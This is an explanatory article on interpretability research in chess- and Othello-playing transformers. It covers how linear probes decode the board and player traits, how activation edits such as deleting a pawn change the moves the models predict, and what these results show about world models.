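# Editing the Board and the Player's Skill Inside Chess-Playing Language Models

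## Chess models trained on move text, and how their activations are edited

Some neural networks have learned to play chess from written game records alone, without being given a board or the rules. Like large language models, they are transformers trained to predict what comes next in a text. They still play mostly legal moves, and researchers can recover the board position and an estimate of how strong the players are from the networks' activations, which are the numbers a network computes on the way from input to output.

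Researchers have also changed those activations while a model was running. They have deleted a pawn from the decoded board without changing the text, or pushed the network toward playing like a stronger player, and then counted legal moves and wins. Much of this work uses Chess-GPT, a pair of transformers by the independent researcher Adam Karvonen. One has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the other has 16 layers and 50 million. He trained both on 16 million human games from the online chess site Lichess (Karvonen, 2024, *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*). The experiments help show whether such a model predicts moves from an internal picture of the board or only from statistics of the text, and whether it uses an estimate of something the text never mentions, such as the players' strength.

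### The text and the hidden position

Chess players name each square by a letter for its column and a number for its row. Two common notations build on this. The same opening moves look like this in each:

PGN: 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.d4 h6 4.Bb5 Bb4+ 5.Bd2 Bxd2+

UCI: e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 f1b5 f8b4 c1d2 b4d2

PGN (Portable Game Notation) gives the piece's initial (N for a knight, no letter for a pawn) and the square where it lands. It marks a capture with "x" and a check with "+". UCI (Universal Chess Interface) gives only the start and end squares, plus a letter when a pawn promotes, as in e7e8q. The last move above is Bxd2+ in PGN and b4d2 in UCI. PGN includes hints about the position that UCI lacks, but it usually omits the start square, so a reader of "Bd2" has to work out that only the bishop on c1 can get there.

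A language model splits text into units called tokens. In Chess-GPT, each token is one of 32 characters. At each point the network outputs a probability for each of the 32, and training adjusts its weights to reduce a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the character that came next. After "4.B" in the text above, eight characters are legal: the letters a to g, and "x", because White's bishop on c1 can capture the pawn on h6. This set depends on where both bishops stand and which pieces block them, which can't be determined from the last few characters alone.

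Chess suits the study of such models because the moves determine the position exactly. A short program can compute the true board after every move, while the board itself never appears in the input. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) proposed chess as a test for this reason in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*. They trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on up to 200,000 games in UCI, with each square as one token. To test whether the model tracks the board, the experimenter adds the token "f1" after the first six moves above and looks at the most probable next token. The bishop on f1 can legally move to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. An answer of g1 would suggest that the model has lost track of which piece stands on f1, and g2 would suggest that it is not accounting for the pawn on that square.

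The model was tested on 1,000 unseen game beginnings of 51 to 100 moves. When the prompt named the piece that the human player moved next, the model's top answer was legal 97.7% of the time. For other movable pieces, it was legal 91.9% of the time. Those pieces often have no sensible move, so they give the model less to learn from. With only 15,000 training games, these figures fell to 74.0% and 65.5%. Toshniwal and colleagues also trained a variant with piece letters inserted into a fraction of the training moves, so that they could prompt it with a letter such as "N" for knight and get a square in response. The best such model named the square of a movable piece of the right type at least 99.6% of the time.

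Player strength is another hidden quantity behind the text. The standard scale for it is the Elo rating. A player's expected score counts a win as 1 and a draw as one half. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by D points, the stronger player's expected score E is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

The international chess federation, FIDE, has given this formula as a close approximation to its official tables. Solving for D turns a score into a rating difference:

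D = 400 · log₁₀(E / (1 − E)).

Karvonen's 16-layer model scored 64% against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish, which he puts at about 1300 Elo. The Elo formula converts that score to a lead of 400 · log₁₀(0.64/0.36), or about 100 points, which puts the model near 1400. The same gain in score adds more points near 0 or 100%. A rise from 50% to 55% adds 35 points, while a rise from 5% to 10% adds 130. At exactly 0 or 100% the rating difference is indeterminate, and FIDE (2023) enters it as 800. Ratings are also comparable only within one pool of players, so Lichess and Stockfish ratings are not on quite the same scale.

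### The residual stream and the linear probe

A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this path as a residual stream. Each layer reads from the vector, computes something and adds its result back:

next x = x + (output of attention) + (output of the MLP).

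Attention brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes the information at a single position. In Chess-GPT, each character of the game has its own vector of 512 numbers. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into a score for every possible next character.

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so its output stays there until another layer cancels it. A board representation computed in the middle layers can therefore remain available to every later layer. This also makes editing simple, because an experimenter can add a vector to the stream just as a layer does.

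To read the board out of the stream, researchers train linear probes. For one square and one layer, Karvonen's probe is

P = softmax(A · W).

A is the 512-number activation vector, and W is a table with 512 rows and 13 columns, one column for each possible content of the square (six kinds of piece in two colours, or nothing). Multiplying them gives 13 scores. Each score is the dot product of A and one column, which multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, so it is large when A points in the same direction as the column. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. A full board needs 64 such classifiers, one per square. Karvonen fitted them on 10,000 games, using the true boards as labels and without changing the network's weights, then tested them on another 10,000 games. The best set classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for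 classifiers on untrained networks.

That figure depends on how the pieces are labelled. In an earlier post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen reports that a probe trained to separate white pieces from black ones at every move reached only 86%. The successful probes separate "mine" from "yours", where "mine" means the side about to move. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, had found the same encoding in a transformer trained on the board game Othello. If a network stores pieces this way, a piece is white when it is "mine" and White is to move, or when it is "yours" and Black is to move. This is an exclusive-or, which no linear function of the two facts can compute, so Karvonen trained one group of probes only at points when White is to move (in PGN text, at the full stop after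 the move number) and another only at points when Black is. He guesses that the network uses this encoding because it learns one procedure for choosing a move and reuses it for both players.

### Editing the stream

Each column of a probe is a direction in the 512-dimensional space, and an edit moves the activations along it:

x′ = x + αp.

The vector p is the direction, for example "my pawn on c2", and the number α is the scale. A negative α erases the pawn and a positive one adds it, without changing the input text. The direction can come from a probe or from contrastive activations, a method that subtracts the average activation on one set of games from the average on another.

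A three-dimensional example shows the arithmetic. Suppose White is to move, with pawns on b2 and c2, and the stream holds x = (2, 1, 3). The direction for "my pawn on c2" is p = (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the direction for "my pawn on b2" is q = (0, 0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. A positive score means "present". The c2 score is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 + 3 × 0 = 2.2, and the b2 score is 3.0. Subtracting different multiples of p from x gives the following.

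| Multiple of p subtracted | Edited vector | c2 score | b2 score | Length of vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 1, 3) | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | (1.6, 0.7, 3) | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 3 | (−0.4, −0.8, 3) | −0.8 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 20 | (−14, −11, 3) | −17.8 | −4.2 | 18.1 |

At 0.5 the probe still detects the c2 pawn, and the network will probably move as before. At 3 the c2 score turns negative while the b2 score stays clearly positive, as intended. At 20 the probe no longer detects the b2 pawn either, because the two directions are not perpendicular. The edit is also now much larger than the rest of the vector. Transformer layers rescale their input to a standard size before using it, so the third number, which the edit didn't touch, shrinks from 80% of the vector's length to 17%.

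Some of this interference is unavoidable in the real model. With 13 directions for each of the 64 squares, there are 832 directions, but at most 512 can be at right angles to one another in a 512-dimensional space.

In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen describes edited models that made the same illegal moves as the unedited one when the scale was too low and produced random characters when it was too high. One remedy is to calculate the scale that brings the probe score to a chosen target t. For a direction of length 1, this scale is x · p − t, which in the toy case gives 3 for a target of −0.8. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) edited a 12-layer model trained on UCI text. They set the length of the edit vector to η times that of the normalised activation, with η = 0.5. Smaller values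 of η did little or nothing, and values above about 5 led to nonsense.

### World model or surface statistics

Researchers use these methods to address an older dispute about what a network can learn from predicting text. Karvonen attributes the sceptical position to Emily Bender and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that the apparent competence of language models is largely deceptive and rests on surface statistics, which are regularities in the text itself. In chess, for example, certain replies follow certain openings, and a piece usually leaves from the square where the text last put it. Enough of these rules of thumb might produce a high rate of legal moves without the network representing the board. The opposing position is that the network builds a world model, an internal representation of the situation the text describes, and predicts from that.

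Good play alone does not show whether a language model has a model of the game or relies on memorized move sequences. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that a lookup table of move sequences could predict every board in tic-tac-toe, yet few people would credit the table with a model of the game. Chess-GPT does not look up whole games. Karvonen sampled 100 of its games, and by the tenth turn none matched any game in the training data. The model could still rely on patterns shorter than a game.

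*You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) disputes the inference that a model trained on strings can capture only string statistics. Early models that counted short word sequences were limited in that way, but neural networks can in principle implement far more abstract systems. This argument establishes that a world model is possible, but experiments must determine whether a given network has one.

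*World Properties without World Models* (2026) makes the sceptics' best recent argument against evidence from probes. It takes four published studies that decoded facts about the world, or experience-like states, from language models, and reruns them on static embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector whatever the context. If a decoder can find a city's location in a fixed word vector, the location was already in the statistics of words, so finding it in a language model is weak evidence of anything more. Li and colleagues address the same concern by calling a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function could read it straight from the input. The objection is weaker for chess than for geography, because a fixed vector for "Nf3" cannot record whether the knight is still on f3 twenty moves later, and the position is not a linear function of the move text.

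Both positions could also be partly right. A network may use an internal representation of the board for some predictions and rules of thumb for others, and Li and colleagues consider it possible that many networks do this.

### Present, able to change the output, relied on

Someone who says that a chess model "has" a board may be making any of three claims:

- The position is present in the activations: a simple probe recovers it from games outside its training set, and does much better than on an untrained network.
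- Changing the decoded position changes the output to match. With the pawn gone from c2, the model's moves fit a board without that pawn.
- The model's ordinary computation relies on the position. On unedited text, later layers work out the next move from this representation and not from some other cue.

High probe accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. In the toy example, suppose that the later layers read only the third number of the vector. The direction p has a zero there, so the edit changes the c2 score from 2.2 to −0.8 but leaves the third number at 3. The probe now indicates that the pawn is missing, but the network's output is unchanged. Li and colleagues describe the general case, in which one part of the activations contains a perfect world model and the later layers read only another part. They add that because the activations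 have hundreds of dimensions, some linear map will often pick out a simple fact about the world that the network never uses.

A probe's accuracy does not show whether a language model uses the property being decoded. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews several experiments that bear on this. In some, researchers made a grammatical property useless for the training task by giving every example the same value, and probes could still learn to decode it. Another group erased properties such as parts of speech from the activations and found that high probe accuracy did not reliably go with a large loss in word prediction. In a third experiment, the model did use the decoded property, since adjusting the activations with the help of a probe for singular and plural improved its performance on sentences that test subject-verb agreement.

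The moves of a chess game determine the position, so any activations that preserve the move text also preserve the information needed to reconstruct the board, and a powerful enough probe could recover it by replaying the game. A linear probe's accuracy is informative only because the probe is too simple to do this. A related danger is that a probe memorises its training data, and Belinkov describes a control that trains the probe on random labels to see whether it still succeeds. Linear probes tend to fail on random labels, which is the desired result, but more complex probes often succeed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that probing should only generate hypotheses, which then need causal tests, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) repeats the warning that later layers may never use what a probe decodes.

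Editing is such a causal test, and a successful edit supports the claim that the decoded board can change the output. It is harder to show that the model relies on that board in normal play. In a normal game the board and the cues in the text agree, so the model could have followed either one to reach its moves. An edit makes them disagree, but the experimenter chooses the edit's strength, and a strong enough edit may override a cue that the model would ordinarily have followed. A failed edit is ambiguous too, because the edit direction may be crude, or the network may write the board at several layers and so restore what the experimenter removed at one. Evidence about reliance therefore has to come partly from unedited games, for instance from the order in which the network computes things. Nanda and colleagues found that in the late stages of Othello games, the legal moves could often be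 read from an earlier layer than the complete board, although editing the board at that stage still changed the moves.

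## The Othello experiments: first board edits and a planted player type

Board editing began with Othello, a simpler game than chess. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Discs never move or leave the board, so a list of the squares played shows which squares are full. The colours are harder to work out, because a disc can change colour many times.

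Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an 8-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million such lists. A program generated the games by picking random legal moves, so the network could learn which moves were legal but not strategy. Othello-GPT has one token for each of the 60 playable squares (the other four are full from the start), and its residual stream has 512 numbers per token, like Chess-GPT's. In unseen games, its most probable move was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues also trained a network on games that never opened with C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02% on sequences it had never seen, so it could not have been reproducing memorised games.

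Linear probes that classified each square as black, white or empty got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than on an untrained network. Li and colleagues then used non-linear probes, small neural networks with one hidden layer, and the best got 1.7% wrong. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe still got about 25% wrong, so the probes were evidently not computing the board by themselves.

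### Editing by gradient descent, then by one vector

To change a disc from white to black in the decoded board, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations x until the probe gave the desired answer:

x′ = x − α · ∂L/∂x.

L is the mismatch between the probe's output and the target board, and α is the step size. The same procedure normally trains a network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the activations change. The edit applies only to the latest token and must be repeated after each later layer, because attention brings in information from earlier tokens that still describe the original board. In one of the paper's examples, the next layer changed the edited disc back, and stopped doing so only after further edits. Editing five layers, starting at layer 4, worked best.

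They tested the method on 1,000 positions that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it cannot. For a target board with N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted as errors both the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. Both sets contain N moves, so each illegal move included means a legal one was left out, and errors come in pairs. An average of 0.12 errors per case therefore means that at most 6 cases in 100 contained an error.

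Nanda and colleagues edited the board with simple addition instead of gradient descent. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy when the researchers labeled squares "mine" and "yours", compared with about 75% for black and white. They could then add the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the residual stream at every layer.

| Edit | Change to the board | Errors per case | Errors with no edit |
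|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent (Li and colleagues) | Flip a disc, reachable position | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Gradient descent (Li and colleagues) | Flip a disc, unreachable position | 0.06 | 2.59 |
| Vector addition (Nanda and colleagues) | Flip a disc | 0.10 | 2.72 |
| Vector addition (Nanda and colleagues) | Erase a disc | 0.02 | 2.73 |

The edits worked at least as well on the unreachable positions. These are the harder test of whether the network has learned something general, since nothing like them appears in training.

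Part of the probe's 99% is easy to achieve, because the move list shows which squares are empty and many discs keep their first colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore measures the probes against a stricter baseline, a board on which no disc ever changes colour. The linear "mine" and "yours" probe closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, so it recovers the results of captures. Nanda and colleagues also found a direction for "this disc has just changed colour". Subtracting it for one disc cut the errors from 1.69 to 0.49 per case. Editing the colour itself has a stronger effect, but this result suggests that the network also uses colour changes to work out the state of the board.

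### Where and when an edit works

In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) edited one layer at a time to find out which layers' representation of the board affects the network's predictions. They chose two possible moves from the same position, gave the network one, and edited its activations to match the board after the other. They then compared the resulting predictions with those the network made when given the other move. Across 50 games, the edits worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. They had no effect in the last two layers, although the probe could read the board there with 99.5% accuracy.

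That failure doesn't show that the network ignores the board. Li and colleagues had also found late edits ineffective, and suggested that too little computation remains after them to turn a new board into new moves. The same reasoning applies to a single-layer network that Hazineh and colleagues trained. It played legal moves about 95% of the time and encoded the board linearly, but edits to that board did not change its moves as expected. Only the final matrix that scores the moves comes after its one layer. A network with four layers behaved much like the one with eight.

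In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, a University of Chicago research project, Baldwin made a more drastic edit. He inverted the probe to calculate a full set of activations from the board of a different game, then replaced the network's own activations at one layer with that set. Over roughly 28,000 replacements, the predictions fitted the new board best when he intervened at layers 4 and 5, although the probe was most accurate at layer 6. The replacement can destroy anything the probe doesn't capture, so the decoded board must contain much of the information the later layers use.

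The effect of game length is harder to interpret. Hazineh and colleagues suspect that the network may rely on surface statistics late in the game, when few continuations are left. But Nanda and colleagues, who edited at every layer, still reduced the errors after move 30 from 1.99 to 0.11 per case, so editing at every layer can control late moves even where a single-layer edit fails. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves also rises towards the end of the game, reaching 7.1% by move 58.

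### A bag of heuristics

In 2024 a group that included Karvonen argued on the forum LessWrong that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag of heuristics", many small rules that each apply to a particular part of the board, rather than one general procedure. For example, one neuron in layer 1 follows the rule "if the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's". The rule doesn't account for whose discs are on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and other parts of the network have to outweigh it.

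In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested how well such rules describe individual neurons. They fitted a short decision tree to each neuron, using the contents of the squares, the latest move and the discs that had just flipped. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, a tree with at most four questions in a row explained more than 70% of the variation in activity. The network still predicted legal moves well when they replaced the activity of such neurons with the trees' outputs, but its performance fell sharply when they removed the neurons' contribution.

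Singh and colleagues also switched off the neurons for one specific pattern, such as a diagonal that makes H3 legal, and compared positions with that pattern to positions where the same move was legal for another reason. For the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 block, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the cases with the pattern and 0.76% of the control cases. The neurons do what their rules describe, but the probability stayed above that threshold in most cases, and the researchers conclude that other mechanisms also contribute.

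The objection counts against the claim that the network learned compact rules for Othello, but much less against the board edits. The rules in layers 5 and 6 take "mine", "yours" and "empty" squares as input, so editing the board triggers different rules and changes which moves the network predicts are legal. Local rules may also explain why edits work on unreachable positions, since a neuron that checks one diagonal can do so whether or not the rest of the board is plausible. The objection does limit how far a successful edit generalises. If the network learned each corner of the board separately, an edit that works on one square may fail on another, and an average over 1,000 cases can hide the failures.

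### Shared structure among the directions

A linear probe for Othello has 192 directions, three for each of 64 squares, and treats them as unrelated. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, asked whether the directions are built from common parts. Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each possible content, which all squares share. It converts the activations into a matrix B and scores each combination as

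score(square, content) = rᵀ B f.

With 52 numbers per square and 2 per content, this probe reached 99% accuracy. It has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probe. Compressing the linear probe to about the same size by an ordinary method gave only 85% accuracy, so the smaller probe's accuracy depends on separating squares from contents.

To edit a disc, Lee and colleagues swapped one content vector for another, kept the square vector, and converted the difference back into a change to the activations. Errors fell almost to zero, even when an edit changed several squares at once. Ordinary linear edits did equally well, so the experiment can't show which description better matches how the network represents the board. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network stores the board in this factored form. They also tried many edit strengths for every test case, so the results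 show what an edit can achieve with careful tuning more than what a fixed strength would achieve.

About 60% of a square's nearest neighbours among the square vectors are also its neighbours on the board, far more than in two control probes. Baldwin had found the same tendency in ordinary linear directions, where it caused side effects when he edited the board. When he flipped a disc on A1, the decoded disc on the adjacent square B2 flipped too, and the network gave a low probability to B4, a legal move on the board he intended. That low probability was consistent with the board he had actually produced, in which both discs were flipped.

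### A planted player type

The moves in a game determine the board but only provide evidence about a player's habits. For a controlled test case, Baldwin generated 5 million games in which the player type is a preference for one of the four corners. The player makes the legal move closest to the preferred corner 80% of the time and a random legal move otherwise. With ten legal moves, a perfect predictor that knew the type would assign a probability of 82% to the preferred move and 2% to each of the others.

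A network trained on these games learned the habit. It favoured the correct corner within the first three moves of a sample game, and it still chose legal moves 98.6% of the time in games without any bias. A linear probe identified the player's type with 99% accuracy. Baldwin trained the same kind of probe on his original network, which had been trained only on unbiased games, and it reached 93%. A player who prefers the top left leaves discs there, so the type can be inferred from the board alone. Only the six-point difference between the probes suggests that the network represents the type itself.

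Editing the player type had mixed results. Baldwin could make another corner's move the most probable by adding the direction for that corner at several layers. The old favourite still stayed more probable than the other legal moves, whereas a complete change of type would have lowered it to their level. He found no setting that reversed a preference from top left to bottom right. Stronger edits gave all moves similar probabilities, legal or not. The type edit also immediately scrambled the decoded board, though later layers repaired it. The effect of a single edit had usually worn off by the time the network made its prediction.

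Editing the board interfered much less with the player type than the reverse. When Baldwin flipped a disc on C2 in the same network, the legal moves changed and the preference for the top left remained. He attributes the difficulty of editing the type to entanglement. Type and disc placement always go together in the training games, so the probe's direction for a type probably also encodes much of the board. Comparing games that reach the same position under different types would better isolate a direction for type. Any edit of playing strength in chess, such as the skill vector in Chess-GPT, faces the same problem, because strong and weak players also tend to reach different positions.

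An edit can still work when the feature it changes is entangled with the board. Baldwin's unbiased network also encodes whose turn it is, and changing this after layer 1 led the later layers to rebuild the board with most of the colours swapped. The moves then largely fitted the other player. This change to the board was the desired result, because "mine" and "yours" depend on whose turn it is.

### Inferring which rules are in force

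Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, planted a hidden variable of another sort. They trained single networks on an equal mixture of games from two rule sets, with nothing in the text to say which one applied. In one variant, NoMidFlip, only the two discs at the ends of a trapped line change colour. Many move lists are legal under both this variant and classic Othello, yet lead to different boards. The best prediction then averages over the two possibilities:

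P(move) = P(Classic) · P(move | Classic) + P(NoMidFlip) · P(move | NoMidFlip).

Suppose the two games are equally likely and each allows eight moves, seven of them shared. Each shared move should get a probability of 12.5%, and each of the two moves legal in only one game should get 6.25%.

The network represents the board in much the same way for both games. Directions from a probe trained on one game could edit the board in the other almost as well as directions from that game's own probe. A separate signal for which game's rules apply arises mainly in layers 4 and 5, and is strongest on squares whose state differs between the two games. Chawla and colleagues traced this signal to a few components and pushed them towards one game or the other, on move lists consistent with both. Among moves legal in exactly one game, Classic's share of the probability was 0.48 before the edit, 0.68 after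 a push towards Classic and 0.01 after a push towards NoMidFlip. The same kind of push on another attention head in layer 5 had no effect.

This result is stronger than Baldwin's because the edit reached a hidden variable and changed the moves in the expected direction, although the shift towards Classic was far from complete. In a related test, adding a direction for NoMidFlip at layer 5 made the moves fit that game better while hardly changing how well a probe could read its board. One likely reason these edits worked better than Baldwin's is that Chawla and colleagues found the components that distinguish the games and tested them on text that doesn't settle which game is being played, whereas Baldwin's games gave constant evidence of the player's true type.

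The best layer to edit depends on the Othello variants involved. In a second variant, DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, and after about twelve moves almost none of its games are also valid in classic Othello. For the rare move lists that are valid in both, the network classifies the game as Classic in its early layers. Edits at layer 5 had no effect, while edits at layers 2 and 3 shifted the moves towards DelFlank. The layer 2 edit also raised the accuracy of the decoded DelFlank board from 67% to 77%.

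### The problem of human games

All the successful edits above used networks trained on games that a program generated. Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 140,000 games from human championships, holding back a fifth of them for testing. Its top move was illegal 5.17% of the time. The best non-linear probes got 9.4% of squares wrong, over five times the error on the network trained on random games.

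The experiment can't separate two possible explanations. One is that human players choose moves for strategic reasons, so a network can predict many of them from habits and openings without tracking every disc. The other is that the human collection was nearly 180 times smaller than the random one. Maps of which discs influenced a prediction fit either explanation. For the network trained on random games, the maps picked out the discs that made the move legal, while for the championship network they also picked out many others, as one would expect if it had learned some strategy. Cao and colleagues cite later evidence, from work by Vafa and others, that a network trained on championship games may accept a move after one opening and reject it after another that leads to the same board. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones also makes most of its games invalid.

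In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen calls the poor results on human games a major caveat, because useful training data rarely comes from random sampling. Nobody can produce working code, for example, by sampling uniformly from all possible programs. Karvonen therefore applied the method to chess, using real games. He had almost as many games as Li and colleagues had in their random Othello dataset, so if the board edits failed, a shortage of data would no longer be an easy explanation.

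## Deleting a piece from Chess-GPT's internal board

Karvonen's collection of Lichess games contains 6.5 billion characters of PGN text and is 120 times larger than the human Othello collection. He trained both versions of Chess-GPT on it for the same number of passes. Each network accepts up to 1,023 characters, enough for about 92 turns. The 16-layer network took 38 hours to train on four consumer graphics cards.

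The 8-layer network makes legal moves 99.6% of the time, and the 16-layer network does so 99.8% of the time. Legal play requires more than knowing how each piece moves. For example, a player may not leave their own king in check, and can castle only if neither the king nor the rook involved has moved.

### How accurate the decoded board is

Karvonen's best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly on the 16-layer network and 99.1% on the 8-layer network. The baseline on untrained networks is high, at about 75%, because many squares are easy to guess. At least half the board is always empty, and a probe can partly guess which pieces have left their starting squares from the length of the text so far.

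Scores for individual pieces separate the trained and untrained networks more clearly. Karvonen uses the F1 score, which for bishops is high only if the probe finds most of the real bishops and most of the bishops it reports are real. Bishops scored about 0.48 and empty squares 0.82 on the untrained networks, while no piece scored below 0.97 on the trained ones. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), a later paper by Karvonen and others, excludes the easy cases, which are empty squares and pieces still on their starting squares. The probe's F1 score then falls only from 0.99 to 0.98.

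Other chess models give less impressive results. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained a 12-layer network on Karvonen's Lichess games, rewritten in UCI. Their probe got 97.0% of all squares right, but only 91.8% of the squares that were occupied or that it classified as occupied. It got worse at locating pieces as the game went on, while its overall accuracy stayed high because more squares were empty. Part of the difference from Karvonen's result may be due to method, since Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer and used the labels "white" and "black" instead of "mine" and "yours".

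High accuracy per square can also hide many boards that contain a mistake. Karvonen's first post on the model, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, appeared in January 2024 with an accuracy of 99.2%, and a commenter on LessWrong objected that this is consistent with getting only half of all positions right. The objection holds because an error rate of 0.8% across 64 squares means an average of 0.51 wrong squares per board. If no board contained more than one error, 49% of boards would be entirely correct. If errors fell on squares independently, the share would be 0.992^64, or 60%.

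| Squares correct | Wrong squares per board | Perfect boards, at most one error each | Perfect boards, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.1% (8 layers) | 0.58 | 42% | 56% |
| 99.2% (first post) | 0.51 | 49% | 60% |
| 99.6% (16 layers) | 0.26 | 74% | 77% |

Karvonen reports accuracy per square, not per board, so the true share of perfect boards is unknown. It is probably higher than the figures in the last column, because errors tend to cluster. For example, a probe that puts a knight on the wrong square usually gets two squares wrong.

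In *Chess-World-Model*, Walker and Lyons (2026) measured both kinds of accuracy on networks they trained directly to output the position after every move. They described each position in 75 parts: the 64 squares, plus details such as whose turn it is and who may still castle. A two-layer transformer got 99.45% of the parts right but only 74.44% of whole positions, and it got every position right in only 12% of games. Independent errors would have left about 66% of positions perfect, so these errors did cluster. Gillin (2026) describes the same pattern in *ChessGPT*, a personal project with another chess transformer. Most decoded boards were perfect, but a few were wrong almost everywhere, with white pawns on the first and last rows, where pawns can never be.

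The objection is a reason to doubt that Chess-GPT's internal board is exact, but little reason to doubt that it is useful. Even on the most favourable assumption in the table, about a quarter of the 16-layer network's decoded boards could contain an error, yet only one in 500 of its moves is illegal. Either most of the errors are on squares that don't affect the chosen move, or some come from the probe rather than the network.

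Accuracy on human games may also overstate accuracy on unusual positions. Walker and Lyons's largest transformer got 99.96% of positions right in human games but 72.93% in games of random legal moves. Much of that drop came from the random games being nearly five times as long. When Walker and Lyons cut the random games to human length, the four types of network they tested at this size scored between 96.6% and 99.0%. An edited board is also unusual, because the moves in the text could not have produced it.

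### The pawn on c2

To test whether the decoded board affects the moves, Karvonen deleted one piece at a time. In his main example, White has a pawn on c2 and a queen on d3, and it is White's turn. The test has five steps:

1. Give the network the game so far and take the most probable character at each point until a move is complete. Here the move is c3.
2. Work out which piece would make that move. Only the pawn on c2 can advance to c3.
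3. Remove the pawn from a copy of the real board. This copy is the target board.
4. Run the network again on the same text, but subtract the "my pawn on c2" vector from the residual stream at several layers.
5. Sample five moves from the edited network and check whether each is legal on the target board.

Karvonen deleted the piece the network was about to move because deleting a random one would make the test too easy. Most legal moves don't involve any given piece and would stay legal after its removal, so the network could pass even if the edit had no effect.

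In the last step, he sampled at a temperature of 1, drawing each character with the probability the network gives it. The five moves can differ from one another and from the one the network rates most likely. He also sampled five moves from the unedited network and graded all the moves on both the target board and the original. The target board has no pawn on c2, so the move c3 is illegal there, but the queen can move from d3 to c2, which the player's own pawn blocks on the original board.

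Karvonen repeated the test on 5,000 positions, or 25,000 sampled moves for each network. These are the shares of legal moves:

| Network | Original board | Target board |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9% | 40.5% |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4% | 92.0% |
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8% | 41.0% |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8% | 90.4% |

Without an edit, about six moves in ten are illegal on the target board, usually because the network moves the piece missing from that board. The edit reduces this to fewer than one in ten, removing 87% of the illegal moves in the 16-layer network and 84% in the 8-layer one. This change is too large to be due to chance. Even if the five moves from each position counted as a single observation, the margin of error on the 92.0% legal-move rate would be less than one percentage point.

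These are the best results Karvonen found after trying different layers and scales, although he did not search every combination. He first set each probe vector to length 1, so the scale is the length of the vector he subtracted at each layer. For the 8-layer network, he edited layers 4 to 7 at a scale of 1.5. For the 16-layer network, he edited every second layer from 5 to 13 at a scale of 2.0. Editing more layers generally required a smaller scale.

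### Choosing the scale for each move

One fixed scale is unlikely to suit every position, so Karvonen also tried a range of scales for each move and looked for one that produced legal moves. He found one about 98% of the time, and treats this figure as an estimate of the best this kind of edit could achieve.

The 98% is hard to compare with the 92.0% because the experimenter checks which moves are legal and then keeps the scale that did well, so each extra scale is another chance to succeed by luck. If every sampled move had a 92% chance of being legal whatever the scale, all five moves would be legal in 66% of attempts, and at least one of four attempts would be perfect about 99% of the time. Real failures probably concentrate in difficult positions, where trying again helps less, so luck is unlikely to account for the whole improvement. The search does suggest that many failures come from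 a badly chosen scale rather than the lack of a usable board in the network to edit.

Calculating each position's scale from a target probe score, which doesn't require looking at the answer, did not help. A target of −10 worked well, but the legal move rate was still 1 to 2 points lower than with one scale for every position. This is a little surprising, since this method gives every deleted piece the same low score. It suggests that the probe's score is only a rough guide to what the later layers respond to.

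### Blurred pawns and less successful edits

Karvonen also used the probes to draw heat maps of the white pawns' positions as represented in the network's activations. After the edit, the pawn on c2 had disappeared, but the other white pawns had also become much less distinct, which Karvonen had not intended.

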